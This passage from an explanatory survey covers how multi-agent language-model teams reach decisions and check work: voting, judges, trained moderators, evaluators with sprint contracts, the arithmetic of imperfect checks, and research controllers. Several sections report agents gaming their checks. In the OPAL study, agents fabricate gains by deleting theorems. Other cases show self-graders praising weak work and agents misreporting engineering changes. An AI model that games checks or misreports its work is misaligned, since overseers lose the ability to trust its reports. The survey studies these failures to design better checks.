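Zargari Marandi interprets this as a trade-off between engagement and agreement. Agents that could see the current round responded to each other most, while the moderated agents converged most.

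The consensus score is weaker evidence than it looks. It is 1 − (final variance / initial variance), where variance measures how far apart the agents' forecasts are, and negative values count as zero. Random changes can therefore raise the average but not pull it below zero, which helps explain why agents that never saw each other still scored 0.325. If the final variance leaves out silenced agents, silencing an outlier also raises the score even when no agent changes its forecast. The experiment did not measure the forecasts' accuracy, so the extra agreement may have had no value.

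### Voting, consensus or a judge

A team also needs a rule for turning several opinions into one answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such rules in teams of three Llama 3 8B agents. The three consensus rules end the discussion once more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents accept a solution. Under the four voting rules, the agents talk for three turns and then vote. If the vote is tied, they talk for another turn.

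| Test | Average with voting | Average with consensus |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (specialist science) | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

The voting averages leave out approval voting, in which agents may vote for as many answers as they like. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases, because the agents often approved every answer.

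Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. The evidence for voting on reasoning tasks comes almost entirely from two of the three tests, and one of those, MuSR, is doubtful. Its murder mysteries normally offer two suspects, so guessing would score about 50%. If the experiment kept that format, voting scored barely above chance and consensus far below it, which suggests that many consensus teams gave no usable answer. On SQuAD 2.0, voting did better when the text contained the answer, and consensus did better when it didn't.

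Voting took 3.38 rounds on average and consensus took 1.42, mainly because voting teams had to talk for three turns first. The teams therefore differed in how long they talked as well as in their decision rule. The extra discussion probably doesn't explain voting's lead, since accuracy on StrategyQA tended to fall slightly when agents talked longer before voting.

Having agents work more independently improved accuracy on StrategyQA more than switching between voting and consensus did. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points when every agent drafted an answer before the discussion began, and by 7.4 points when agents did not converse and saw only each other's solutions from the previous turn. A moderator that controls what agents see could impose either arrangement.

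In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) tested a judge, a new, neutral agent that read every agent's final answer and wrote the team's answer. Like voting, the judge worked better than consensus on logic tasks and worse on knowledge tasks. Changing what the voters or the judge could read during the decision made little difference.

A judge can help less when it can only choose between finished answers. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) tested teams that built mathematical models of optimisation problems. The stronger of two teams scored 63.0% on its own. When a judge chose between the two teams' solutions, the score fell to 52.0% with one judge model and 59.0% with another, so both judges must have rejected correct solutions from the stronger team. The paper finds that debate between the teams worked better, partly because it could improve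 the solutions.

### When the whole team agrees on a wrong answer

Stopping a debate once the models agree is risky even with stronger and more varied models. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran four-round debates among Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B on 4,158 questions from MMLU-Pro. The models disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of those (24%) they all ended up agreeing on a wrong answer.

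Their alternative stopping rule needs no moderator model. Each agent gives a probability for every option, and the system averages these and keeps each option that reaches a cut-off. The researchers set the cut-off using questions with known answers, so that the correct option is kept about 95% of the time. If exactly one option remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person. For example, if the cut-off is 0.10 and the averages are 0.80 for option B and 0.12 for option D, a person has to choose between B and D, even if every agent favours B.

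After the last round, this rule would have referred 82% of the unanimous wrong answers to a person, along with 32% of the unanimous right ones. A simpler rule, which acts only when the top option averages at least 0.95, would have referred 79% and 27%. Results varied widely by subject: in law, the first rule referred nearly everything, including 96% of the unanimous right answers, while in mathematics it referred only 11% of the unanimous wrong ones.

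The 95% figure applies when the designers fix the number of rounds in advance, but not when a system checks after every round and stops as soon as one option is left. Wang and colleagues still found that such a system, on the questions it answered itself, was usually more accurate than one that stopped when the agents agreed.

### Training a moderator

Telling a model to moderate does not necessarily make it good at moderating. Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Moderator*, had two Llama 3.1 8B agents debate for up to five rounds. After each round, a moderator based on the same model either continued the debate or stopped it and gave an answer. Across five tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, the average scores were:

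| Who or what decides | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent, reasoning step by step | 52.8% |
| Majority vote | 52.0% |
| Consensus | 53.1% |
| Prompted judge | 52.8% |
| Prompted moderator | 52.7% |
| Trained moderator | 57.3% |

The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The moderator earned rewards for stopping when at least one agent had the right answer, for continuing when neither did, for giving the right answer itself, and for following the output format. Scores rose on all five tests, although the training questions resembled those in only two of them.

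Most of the gain came from the trained moderator discarding fewer correct answers. The prompted moderator answered wrongly in 185 (13%) of the 1,404 debates in which an agent had proposed the right answer. The trained moderator did so in 45 (3%) of 1,362 such debates.

The trained moderator seems to work best when it both decides when to stop and chooses the answer. When it controlled only the stopping, the average was 52.3% with a vote choosing the answer and 54.1% with a prompted judge choosing it. When it only chose the answer, after a fixed three rounds, the average was 51.9%. The last result makes it less likely that training simply taught the moderator to solve the questions by itself, because that skill should have helped after a fixed number of rounds too.

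Prompting was less of a disadvantage with another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, where the prompted moderator averaged 56.5%, ahead of majority voting at 53.5% but behind a prompted judge at 58.1% and the trained moderator at 60.8%. Prompted moderators also often let debates run for nearly all five rounds. The GPT-4o moderators in *Beyond Frameworks* usually stopped after one round without special training, so this tendency may depend on the model, the prompt or the task.

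## Evaluators that accept or reject work against agreed criteria

A moderator steers a discussion as it happens, while an acceptance check takes place when a worker submits something and leaves the worker free to choose how to produce it. The check's value depends on the standard applied and on how well the evaluator can test the work against it. On the web-service team, the standard required a test that reproduced the slowdown, and the evaluator ran that test itself.

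### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a system that builds whole web applications from a request of one to four sentences. A planner agent writes the specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator tests it. All three run on Claude, which is made by Anthropic, where Rajasekaran works.

The evaluator is separate from the generator because agents that graded their own work tended to praise it, even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate evaluator is still lenient, since it is also a language model. But Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

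The first version of the system worked like this:

1. The planner expands the request into a product specification. It describes the features and the broad technical design but leaves out detailed implementation, because a wrong detail at this point would spread into everything built on it.
2. The generator takes one feature for the next stage of work, called a sprint. It proposes what it will build and how to verify that it works. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on a "sprint contract". Only then does the generator write any code.
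3. The generator builds the feature, checks its own work and hands it over.
4. The evaluator opens the running application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. It also tests the server and the database.
5. The evaluator scores product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each score has a minimum, and if any one falls short, the sprint fails and the generator receives a detailed account of what went wrong.

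Setting a minimum for each score prevents high scores on some criteria from making up for a low score on another. For example, if a sprint scores 3 out of 10 for functionality and 9 on each of the other three criteria, its average is 7.5, but it would still fail if the minimum for each score were 6.

The agents communicate through files. One writes a file, and another replies in the same file or a new one. The evaluator can therefore test the work against the contract's original wording, even if the agents' histories have been summarised by then.

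The contracts were detailed. In one run, the contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria for a single feature, a level editor for games. These are three of the failures that the evaluator reported in that run:

| Agreed criterion | What the evaluator found |
|---|---|
| Dragging the rectangle tool fills an area with the chosen tile | The tool placed tiles only where the drag started and ended |
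| The user can select and delete a character's starting point | The delete key needed two settings, and clicking the point changed only one of them |
| Other software can reorder animation frames through the server | The server read the word "reorder" as a frame number and returned an error |

*Verify by Doing* (2026) uses a more explicit format for criteria, which both the worker and the evaluator receive. Each entry has a criterion, a plan listing the observations needed to check it, the evidence that would count against it, and a rule for what to do if the evidence is inconclusive. For the web service, the criterion might be that the new query causes the slowdown. The plan would be to time the pages on a test server where only the query has changed, and a load time of 0.2 seconds would count against that explanation. If nobody could set up the server, the cause would stay unconfirmed.

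### One game maker, built twice

To see what the full system added, Rajasekaran gave it and a single agent the same one-sentence request, with both running on Claude Opus 4.5. The request was for a program to make retro 2D video games, with editors for levels and characters and a mode for playing the games.

| | Single agent | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
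| Could the author play a game made with it? | No, nothing responded to the controls | Yes, with some faults |

The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, but the code connecting the characters to the game was broken. The full system planned 16 features over ten sprints and produced a more polished program with a working game. The game's character sank into a platform after jumping onto it, and a wall too high to jump blocked the way.

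The full system cost 22 times as much as the single agent and took 18 times as long. Its planner also set a far more ambitious goal. For $200, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best result, or told it to keep testing and repairing its program. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. It also rests on one request and on the judgment of the person who built the system. Because the baseline was a single agent, the comparison doesn't show whether a team in free conversation would have done worse.

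The list of bugs is better evidence that the evaluator helped, since each was a specific fault in work the generator had already checked and handed over. The generator might still have found some of them itself with more time to test.

### Tuning the evaluator and its criteria

In early runs, the evaluator would find a real problem, dismiss it as minor, and approve the work. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed its prompt to correct them. After several rounds, the grading seemed reasonable, though the evaluator still missed bugs in parts of the program it had not explored thoroughly.

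This tuning makes the game-maker result harder to interpret. Rajasekaran adjusted the evaluator until the two agreed, and then judged the finished program. Someone with different standards might have seen less improvement.

An earlier experiment with web-page design shows how criteria can influence the work before any evaluation. Both the generator and the evaluator were given overall design quality, originality, technical craft and usability as criteria. The first two carried more weight because Claude already did well on the others. Rajasekaran also gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores so that its judgments would be closer to the author's and its scoring would stay consistent. The generator then revised each page 5 to 15 times in response to the evaluator's criticism, which took up to four hours.

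Even the first versions were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. Some of the benefit of an evaluator-directed system may therefore come from telling the worker what good work looks like, which doesn't require an evaluator. The exact wording of the criteria also affected the results, and a phrase saying that the best designs are "museum quality" pushed the pages towards one look.

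Scores generally rose over the rounds and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran often preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. The designs also tended to become more complicated as the generator responded to criticism. It would be sensible to keep every version instead of assuming the latest is best, as with the debates that drifted away from good answers.

Later rounds sometimes helped. When asked for a Dutch art museum's website, the generator had produced a polished but predictable dark page by the ninth round. In the tenth, it replaced the page with a three-dimensional gallery that visitors navigate through doorways. The generator itself chose to change direction. Its instructions were to refine the design if scores were improving and to try something different otherwise.

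### What a stronger model made unnecessary

Rajasekaran treats each component of the system as an assumption about what the model cannot do alone. An earlier system periodically cleared the agent's context and started a new agent from a handoff note, partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early when it seemed to be nearing its context limit. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the new system didn't need the resets.

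Because the new system was slow and expensive, Rajasekaran tried to simplify it further. A drastically simplified version did not match the original's performance and made it hard to tell which parts had mattered, so Rajasekaran began removing one component at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work, which was another reason to expect the model to need less support. Rajasekaran removed the sprints and had the evaluator test the whole application after the build instead of one feature at a time. Rajasekaran kept the planner because the generator built programs with fewer features without it.

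The evaluator's usefulness now depended on the task. Rajasekaran considered it unnecessary overhead for work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still caught important faults in work at the edge of the model's ability. Stronger models have come out since, and they can probably do more work reliably without an evaluator.

A test of the simplified system, in which it built a music production program, shows what the evaluator cost:

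| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| Three evaluations | 25 minutes | $10.39 |
| Two further rounds of building | 1 hour 13 minutes | $42.77 |
| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The evaluations took only 8% of the budget, but the building work that followed took another 34%. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, a round later, that the record button switched on without recording anything. It couldn't judge how the music sounded, because Claude can't hear. The total cost was lower than the game maker's $200, but the two programs are too different for the comparison to show how much the simplification saved.

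### When an imperfect check helps

A little arithmetic shows why the worker's ability matters so much. Suppose a draft is right with probability p. The evaluator passes a right draft with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. The share of accepted work that is right is then:

share right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose 60% of a worker's drafts are right (p = 0.6), and the evaluator accepts 90% of the right drafts (a = 0.9) and 30% of the wrong ones (b = 0.3). Out of 100 drafts, it accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the 66 accepted drafts are right. If the worker submits a new draft after each rejection, it needs 100/66, or about 1.5, drafts on average to get one accepted.

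Now suppose the evaluator is more lenient and b = 0.8. It passes 32 of the 40 wrong drafts, and 63% of the accepted work is right, barely better than the 60% without a check. Passing the check multiplies the odds that a draft is right by a/b, so a check that passes right and wrong drafts equally often doesn't raise the share of accepted work that is right, however strict it is.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the formula for a team that can make at most N attempts:

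chance of delivering right work = share right × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = pa + (1 − p)b

Here s is the chance that the evaluator accepts a given draft. In the first example, the chance of delivering a correct draft is 54% with one attempt, 79% with three, and at most 82% with any number. The chance with one attempt is lower than the 60% without a check because, of every hundred drafts, the evaluator rejects six that are correct. It also reduces the number of wrong drafts delivered from 40 to 12. Whether this is better overall depends on how much harm a wrong result does compared with no result.

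The next table keeps the same evaluator (a = 0.9, b = 0.3) and changes only the worker.

| Drafts that are right | Accepted drafts that are right | Gain from the check | Drafts needed per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 9 points | 3.0 |
| 20% | 43% | 23 points | 2.4 |
| 60% | 82% | 22 points | 1.5 |
| 95% | 98% | 3 points | 1.1 |

The check helps most when the worker succeeds some of the time. If the worker is very weak, wrong drafts still outnumber right ones after the check, and if it is very strong, it makes few mistakes to catch. This fits Rajasekaran's experience with Opus 4.6, although a three-point gain could still justify the check if mistakes have serious consequences.

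In practice, a and b also depend on which model does the work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured the gain from a check, which they call "verifier gain", for 37 models on nine kinds of task. Verifier gain predicted well how much a model's accuracy rose when it retried, up to ten times, until a checker accepted an answer. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker from another model family. Gains were largest on mathematical and logical tasks.

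Models that were better at solving problems also accepted more of their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gained little from self-checking because they already checked their work unprompted. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. By this reasoning, the evaluator in Rajasekaran's system was at a disadvantage because it ran on the same model as the generator. It partly made up for this by using the program, which gave it evidence that the code alone did not.

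### Retries that repeat the same mistake

The calculations so far assume that each new draft is independent and has the same chance of being right. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so a worker that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again.

Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the worker always gets them right. The other half are hard, and it gets them right 20% of the time. On average 60% of first drafts are right, as before, and the evaluator is the same. Here is how reliable an acceptance is on each attempt:

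| Accepted on | Share that is right |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 82% |
| Second attempt | 58% |
| Third attempt | 46% |

Most easy tasks pass on the first attempt, so later attempts are nearly all at hard tasks, where most drafts are wrong. If the worker keeps trying until the evaluator accepts a result, 71% of the final results are right instead of 82%. In the extreme case where the worker repeats the same mistake on every attempt, the figure drops back to 60%, because the evaluator eventually accepts each wrong answer. Limiting retries and then handing the task to a person prevents much of this.

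Real models show the same dependence between attempts. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B solved an average of 27% of 128 mathematics problems per attempt. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. Given its success rate on each problem, the expected figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of training models for mathematics, likewise finds that an answer that passes only after many failures is more likely to be a false positive. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) concluded that weaker models could not reach top-level performance on programming tasks simply by resubmitting until the tests passed, because some programs with subtle bugs also passed.

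Adding more evaluators may not help either, since they can make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one mathematics test each passed at least six of eight judge models. A majority vote raises the share of accepted work that is right only if it increases the pass rate of right drafts by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. If each judge passes 90% of right drafts and 70% of wrong ones, a majority of three independent judges passes 97% and 78%. When 60% of drafts are right, the share of accepted work that is right then falls slightly, from 66% to 65%. A very large panel would pass nearly every draft.

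Feedback can break the assumption in a more useful way. A generator that learns why the rectangle tool failed is more likely to get it right in the next draft, so p rises. But the generator also learns what the evaluator looks for, which can raise b.

### Workers that exploit the acceptance rule

In *OPAL*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent satisfies a weak acceptance rule without doing the real work. The agent had to improve collections of mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each proof. A typical goal was to shorten the code, and the easiest way to do that is to delete a theorem, which defeats the purpose of the collection.

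To prevent this, the researchers wrote a contract of eight rules. For example, the agent may not change the statements of the project's main theorems or add unproved assumptions. It can reorganise nearly everything else. Software outside the agent's reach checks that the agent followed the rules and remeasures the improvement, so the agent can't fake a gain by tampering with its own measuring tools.

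Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 30 tasks under three conditions. Afterwards, the researchers applied the full contract to all the results.

| Contract | Results accepted at the time | Fabricated gains | Genuine gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown and enforced | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| Shown but not enforced | 27 | 2 | 25 |
| Neither shown nor enforced | 27 | 13 | 14 |

The zero in the first row is true by definition, since a result that broke the contract could not be accepted. Without a contract, nearly half the accepted gains were fabricated, mostly by deleting content. Showing the agent the rules without enforcing them prevented most of these fabrications, much as Rajasekaran's criteria improved the first version of a web page. Enforcement was still needed to catch the remaining two, because they looked like ordinary improvements. Each task had only one run per condition, so the difference between 25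 and 26 genuine gains means little.

Better measuring tools were a poor substitute for the contract. With the contract, 87% of the agents' results were valid, compared with between 33% and 53% without it, depending on which tools the agents had.

With the contract in place, 34 results in the full set of 162 tasks failed a check. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these failures to overconfidence rather than cheating. The agent often stopped because it believed its work was valid. The contract also rejects some legitimate changes, such as replacing a theorem with a more general one.

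The agent in *OPAL* had no say in its contract, while the generator in Rajasekaran's system proposes the criteria for its own work. This helps the generator and evaluator agree on testable criteria, but the generator can also propose criteria that are easy to meet, which the evaluator's review has to catch before the sprint begins.

### Checks on a task with many parts

A task with many parts gives errors more chances to enter, which makes checking more valuable. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, models a task with n subtasks in which a single surviving error spoils the result. Let p now stand for the error rate on each subtask, and let d be the share of errors that the evaluator detects. An error gets through with probability p(1 − d), so:

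chance of failure = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

If a task has five subtasks, each with a 10% error rate, it fails 41% of the time without a check. An evaluator that detects 75% of errors cuts this to 12%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the evaluator is equally likely to detect each one, and that every detected error gets fixed. The last assumption is optimistic. If the same worker redoes each rejected subtask with the same 10% error rate, and the evaluator also rejects a tenth of the correct work, the failure rate is 14%. Shared errors could change the failure rate much more. For example, if the planner misreads the request, all five subtasks may be wrong in the same way, and an evaluator working from the same specification may accept them all.

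Long tasks need far better evaluators. With 50 subtasks and the same 75% detection rate, the whole task fails 72% of the time. The evaluator would have to detect about 97.5% of errors to bring that back to 12%. Banu notes that the error amplification Kim and colleagues measured in real teams is consistent with this, though their measure differs from the one in this model.

### A rule-based check on engineering changes

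An evaluator can be a set of fixed rules instead of a language model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, use such rules to decide whether an agent's change may enter a company's official engineering design. Their main example is a cooling plate for a battery. Even when every tool has reported success, an agent might report that it has widened the plate's channels when the saved file still has the old width, or it might support a new design with a simulation of the old one.

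The comparison system already tracked versions, kept proposed changes separate from the official design, blocked a change if the official design had changed in the meantime, and set aside expired results. But it had no rules for checking the engineering itself, such as whether a change had taken effect or whether the evidence supported the conclusion. The evaluator in the full system added those rules.

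One language model, Qwen3.6-35B, worked on 72 task runs under each system. A third of the runs were normal, a third had ambiguous requirements, and in the rest the circumstances changed partway through. A program simulated the engineering tools. If the agent hadn't finished after six turns, a person took over.

| | Comparison system | With engineering rules |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 52 | 54 |
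| Committed a hazardous change | 16 | 0 |
| Handed over to a person | 4 | 18 |
| Unsafe attempts | 28 | 64 |
| Tokens used | 56,906 | 129,501 |

The rules hardly changed how many runs the agent completed, but most of the runs that would have put a hazardous change into the design went to a person instead. Token use more than doubled, presumably because a blocked agent kept trying, which would also explain the larger number of unsafe attempts. On the normal runs, the agent completed all 24 under both systems and used almost the same number of tokens. A rule-based check adds very few tokens when the worker makes no mistakes, whereas an evaluator like Rajasekaran's has to use the program whether or not there are mistakes.

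The same rules that blocked changes also defined which changes counted as hazardous, so the result of zero shows that the software followed its specification. It does not measure how many unforeseen hazards the rules would catch. The experiment also involved a single agent, so it tests an acceptance check but not teamwork.

Wang and colleagues ran the same tasks with a scripted agent that followed a fixed procedure in place of the language model. The scripted agent completed 69 of 72 runs with the engineering rules and 42 with the comparison system, a gain of 27, while the language model gained two. An evaluator's value therefore depends on both how often the worker is wrong to begin with and whether it can use a rejection to fix the problem.

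A later test with real design tools exposed a weakness in the check. The agent's work included 18 metal brackets whose records showed that the mounting points no longer met the requirements. The software that passed information to the rules always reported that the mounting points matched, so all 18 entered the official design. A separate audit script then passed 17 of them because it misread how far the holes had moved. One bracket's records showed the centre of a hole half a millimetre beyond the edge of the plate. After the researchers corrected how the software passed on these records, the rules rejected all 18 brackets and accepted a normal one.

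## Controllers that choose the next direction of work

After each round of work, a controller chooses what the team should do next. An acceptance check is not enough for this because it only shows whether a piece of work passes. A rejected design may need a small correction or a completely different approach, and an accepted one may still be worth improving.

The choice of direction matters most when each attempt takes a lot of resources. In automated research, one attempt can mean writing a program, training a model and measuring the result, so a bad choice wastes a large share of the budget.

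### One decision per round

BRED, the system in *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research*, gives this decision to a language model. It keeps two records for the model to read. The "Champion" is the best tested solution so far, stored with its code, its score and a description of its mechanism in at most twelve words. The log has one entry per round, with the decision, each candidate's score or the reason it failed, and a short lesson. Each round has four steps:

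1. Decide: the controller reads both records, the remaining budget and a survey of published approaches, then chooses an action.
2. Generate: other agents turn the decision into three to five candidate ideas, depending on the task.
3. Run: a coding agent builds and tests each idea in its own copy of the starting code, and tries to repair failures.
4. Record: the best candidate replaces the Champion only if its score is strictly better. A model then writes the lesson for the log.

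A bad round therefore costs time and money but never loses the best solution.

The lesson may record only what the team tried, with which settings, and how it scored. For the slow web service, an entry could state that pages took 2 seconds with 5 database connections and 0.2 seconds with 50, but not explain why. This rule keeps later rounds from relying on a causal explanation drawn from one noisy measurement. The controller interprets the evidence afresh each time, although a factual mistake in a lesson would still mislead it.

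The controller's four actions differ in the code they start from and in whether the agents read new research papers:

| Action | Starting code | New research papers? |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new line | The original baseline | Yes |
| Extend | The Champion | Yes |
| Refine | The Champion | No |
| Stop | None; the system delivers the Champion | No |

Along with the action, the controller writes an instruction of up to 40 words and a reason that cites the log. People can also inspect this reason later. The instruction sets a goal and leaves the method to the other agents. The prompt gives "find a better method" as an example that is too vague, and a specific change to one named design as an example that is too narrow. It also rules out lists of specific settings. If a setting is essential, the controller can add it as a hard constraint, which every candidate receives word for word.

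Ordinary code can override the action:

- Until a Champion exists, every round starts from the baseline.
- After three extensions in a row without progress, another extension becomes a new line.
- In the last 30% of rounds, the controller may only refine or stop. The rule against stopping soon after an improvement applies only before then.

After an override, the round uses a standard instruction instead of the controller's own.

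### A forecasting run, round by round

In one test, BRED had to improve a program that forecasts ETTh1, a set of hourly readings from an electricity transformer. The score was the mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and actual values, so lower is better. The baseline program scored 0.4382. BRED could run up to ten rounds, with three candidates in each.

| Round | Action | Best error in the round |
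|---|---|---|
| 1 | New line | 0.4608 |
| 2 | New line | 0.4947 |
| 3 | New line | 0.5443 |
| 4 | New line | 0.4226 |
| 5 | Extend | 0.4193 |
| 6 | Extend | 0.4184 |
| 7 | Extend | 0.4172 |
| 8 | Refine | 0.4172 |
| 9 | Stop | – |

The first three rounds followed strong designs from the controller's survey, and all did worse than the baseline. In round 4, the controller concluded that these designs didn't suit the task and set a new goal of modelling how the different readings affect each other. That produced the first Champion. Each of the next three rounds added a mechanism to address a weakness in the previous Champion. Refinement in round 8 changed the result only in the fifth decimal place. The controller then stopped, noting that the gains had ended and that the Champion already beat the strongest approach in its survey.

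The model made fewer of these choices than the table suggests. There was no Champion in the first four rounds, so the code allowed only starting a new line or stopping. From round 8, it allowed only refining or stopping. The controller had a wide choice in just three rounds, and it extended the Champion each time. It probably contributed more by changing the goal in round 4.

BRED's final error was 1.7% lower than that of InternAgent, another research system, running on the same models. But BRED ran 24 experiments, while InternAgent improves its ideas before testing them and then runs only three.

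Choosing the best of 24 scores also favours lucky results. The researchers checked for this on only one of their four tasks, detecting depression from speech. The winning program first scored 0.602 on a scale from 0 to 1, then 0.616 when they measured it again with new random seeds. That is reassuring, though both measurements used recordings of the same 188 people.

### How much history the controller needs

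The researchers then varied what the controller could read, and repeated the forecasting task and a task in classifying images.

| What the controller read | Forecasting error | Image accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.4299 | 83.71% |
| The last round only | 0.4244 | 84.01% |
| The Champion and the full log | 0.4172 | 84.63% |

Results on both tasks improved with more history. Without any history, the forecasting system found its best solution in round 4, did not improve on it in the remaining six rounds, and repeated some earlier directions.

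Reading the log may not have caused the whole improvement, because a controller with no history also lost the Champion and had to start every round from the baseline. Letting it build on the best code without reading the log would have separated the two effects. But the agents that generated ideas could read the full log in every condition, which may have made the controller's own history look less useful than it is.

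Chance is another possible explanation. In round 1 there is no history to read, so the three conditions should perform alike. Yet the last-round-only condition beat the baseline of 0.4382 in that round, while the full-history condition reached only 0.4608. The difference between these two conditions is larger than the final gap of 0.0127 between full history and none. The best score over a whole run should vary less than the score from one round, but the paper gives only one result per condition and no margins of error.

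The experiment compares a well-informed controller with poorly informed ones. No condition let the agents read the log and decide together by conversation, so the experiment doesn't show that a separate controller is better than free-form discussion. All the runs used the same controller model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so another model might need more or less history.

BRED's measure of success also ignores how complicated or slow a program is. The Champion is whichever program scores best on one number. The paper warns that such a system will exploit anything the number fails to constrain, which is why the candidates can't change the evaluation.

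### Search rules and fixed schedules

A controller does not have to be a language model. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeScientist*, let a formula choose the direction. Their system keeps research plans in a tree, where each branch has a value Q, the average score of the experiments on it. The system picks a branch at random, with a probability proportional to:

Q^α, where α = min(1/r, 10)

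Here r is the share of the token budget that remains. Suppose one branch has a value of 0.8 and another 0.6. With the full budget left, α is 1 and the system picks the better branch 57% of the time. This rises to 64% with half the budget left, when α is 2, and to 95% with a tenth left. The system therefore explores while enough budget remains to use what it learns, then concentrates on what has worked. For an untried plan, the formula combines the value of the parent branch with a model's estimate of the plan's promise.

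On 12 AI research tasks, *PrimeScientist* scored 10.3% higher on average than AutoResearch, a system that keeps building on its current best solution. *PrimeScientist* used the same token budget and made about half as many attempts. With the other components held fixed, the changing exponent also did better overall than choosing branches at random, always picking the best branch, or keeping the exponent constant.

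The formula uses only scores, so it treats two branches that both average 0.5 alike, even if one contains a very good idea with a small bug. A model that reads the log could detect the bug. Because Q is an average, a branch with one excellent result and several poor ones can look mediocre, even though the aim is to find the single best solution. The budget counts tokens but not the processor time that experiments use, which may cost more.

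Fixed schedules are simpler still. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 or 80 ideas at a time over ten rounds. In the second batch, half the ideas were variations on earlier successes and half were new. The share of new ideas then fell on a schedule set in advance.

On one task, training a small model to solve mathematics problems, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student solution in a university class. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that result in round 2, and later rounds didn't improve on it. On a second task, speeding up the training of a language model, Claude Opus 4.5 found its best solution in round 9. A schedule that depends only on the round number can't adjust to this difference in timing.

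Schedules do at least change how a system spends its effort. *MLEvolve* (2026) gradually shifts from exploring to refining, and measures the effective number of branches in use, which is 4 if a system divides its effort equally among four branches. This number fell from 4.8 to 2.8 during *MLEvolve*'s search, but stayed near 4.3 under a standard search rule, which kept spreading effort across branches after good ones had emerged.

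*EvoX* (2026) revises the search strategy itself during the run. It outperformed other evolutionary systems on most of nearly 200 tasks, and in one example it kept finding improvements where a search with a fixed balance between exploring and refining had stalled.

The BRED paper does not test its controller against any of these rules, so it is unclear whether the language model chooses better than a good formula would. The paper mentions an earlier study in which a bandit, a statistical rule that learns from past results which option works best, chose between two options better than a language model did.

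BRED's image run also suggests that fixed rules can help. After one failed extension, the controller abandoned an improving line of work and spent three rounds on new lines, none of which beat the Champion. The code then limited the controller to refining, and accuracy rose from 83.91% to 84.63%.

### The puppeteer, a controller trained by reward

BRED's controller follows a prompt and doesn't learn from one task to the next. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead used reinforcement learning to train a controller, the "puppeteer", that picks which agent works next. The agents differ in their underlying model, tools and way of reasoning, such as breaking down a problem, criticising an answer or revising it.

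At step t, the puppeteer reads the state S(t), which contains the outputs so far and other information about the agents, and picks an agent a(t). The agent produces an output o(t), and the system adds it to the state:

a(t) ~ π(S(t), task), S(t+1) = Φ(S(t), o(t))

π is the puppeteer's policy, which gives each agent a probability, and Φ is the rule for updating the state. The run ends when the puppeteer picks a special "terminator" agent or runs out of steps. Up to three chains of agents, each with at most four steps, work in parallel, and a majority vote decides the answer.

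The reward combines quality and cost. It starts at the last step, T, and works backwards:

R(T) = r − λC(T)

R(t) = γR(t+1) − λC(t), for earlier steps

C(t) = F · log(1 + t/φ)

For questions with a known answer, r is 1 if the team is right and 0 if it is wrong. For open-ended tasks, r is a quality score between 0 and 1. F measures the computation used in a step, φ is the maximum number of steps, λ = 0.1 sets the weight of cost, and γ = 0.99 slightly discounts later rewards.

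Suppose F is 1, φ is 4 and the logarithm is natural. A correct answer then earns 0.93 after two steps and 0.79 after four, while a wrong answer earns −0.06 after two and −0.18 after four. If the team has a 60% chance of being right after two steps, two more steps are worthwhile only if they raise that chance to about 74%. The designers' choice of λ therefore affects how much extra steps must improve the chance of a correct answer to be worthwhile.

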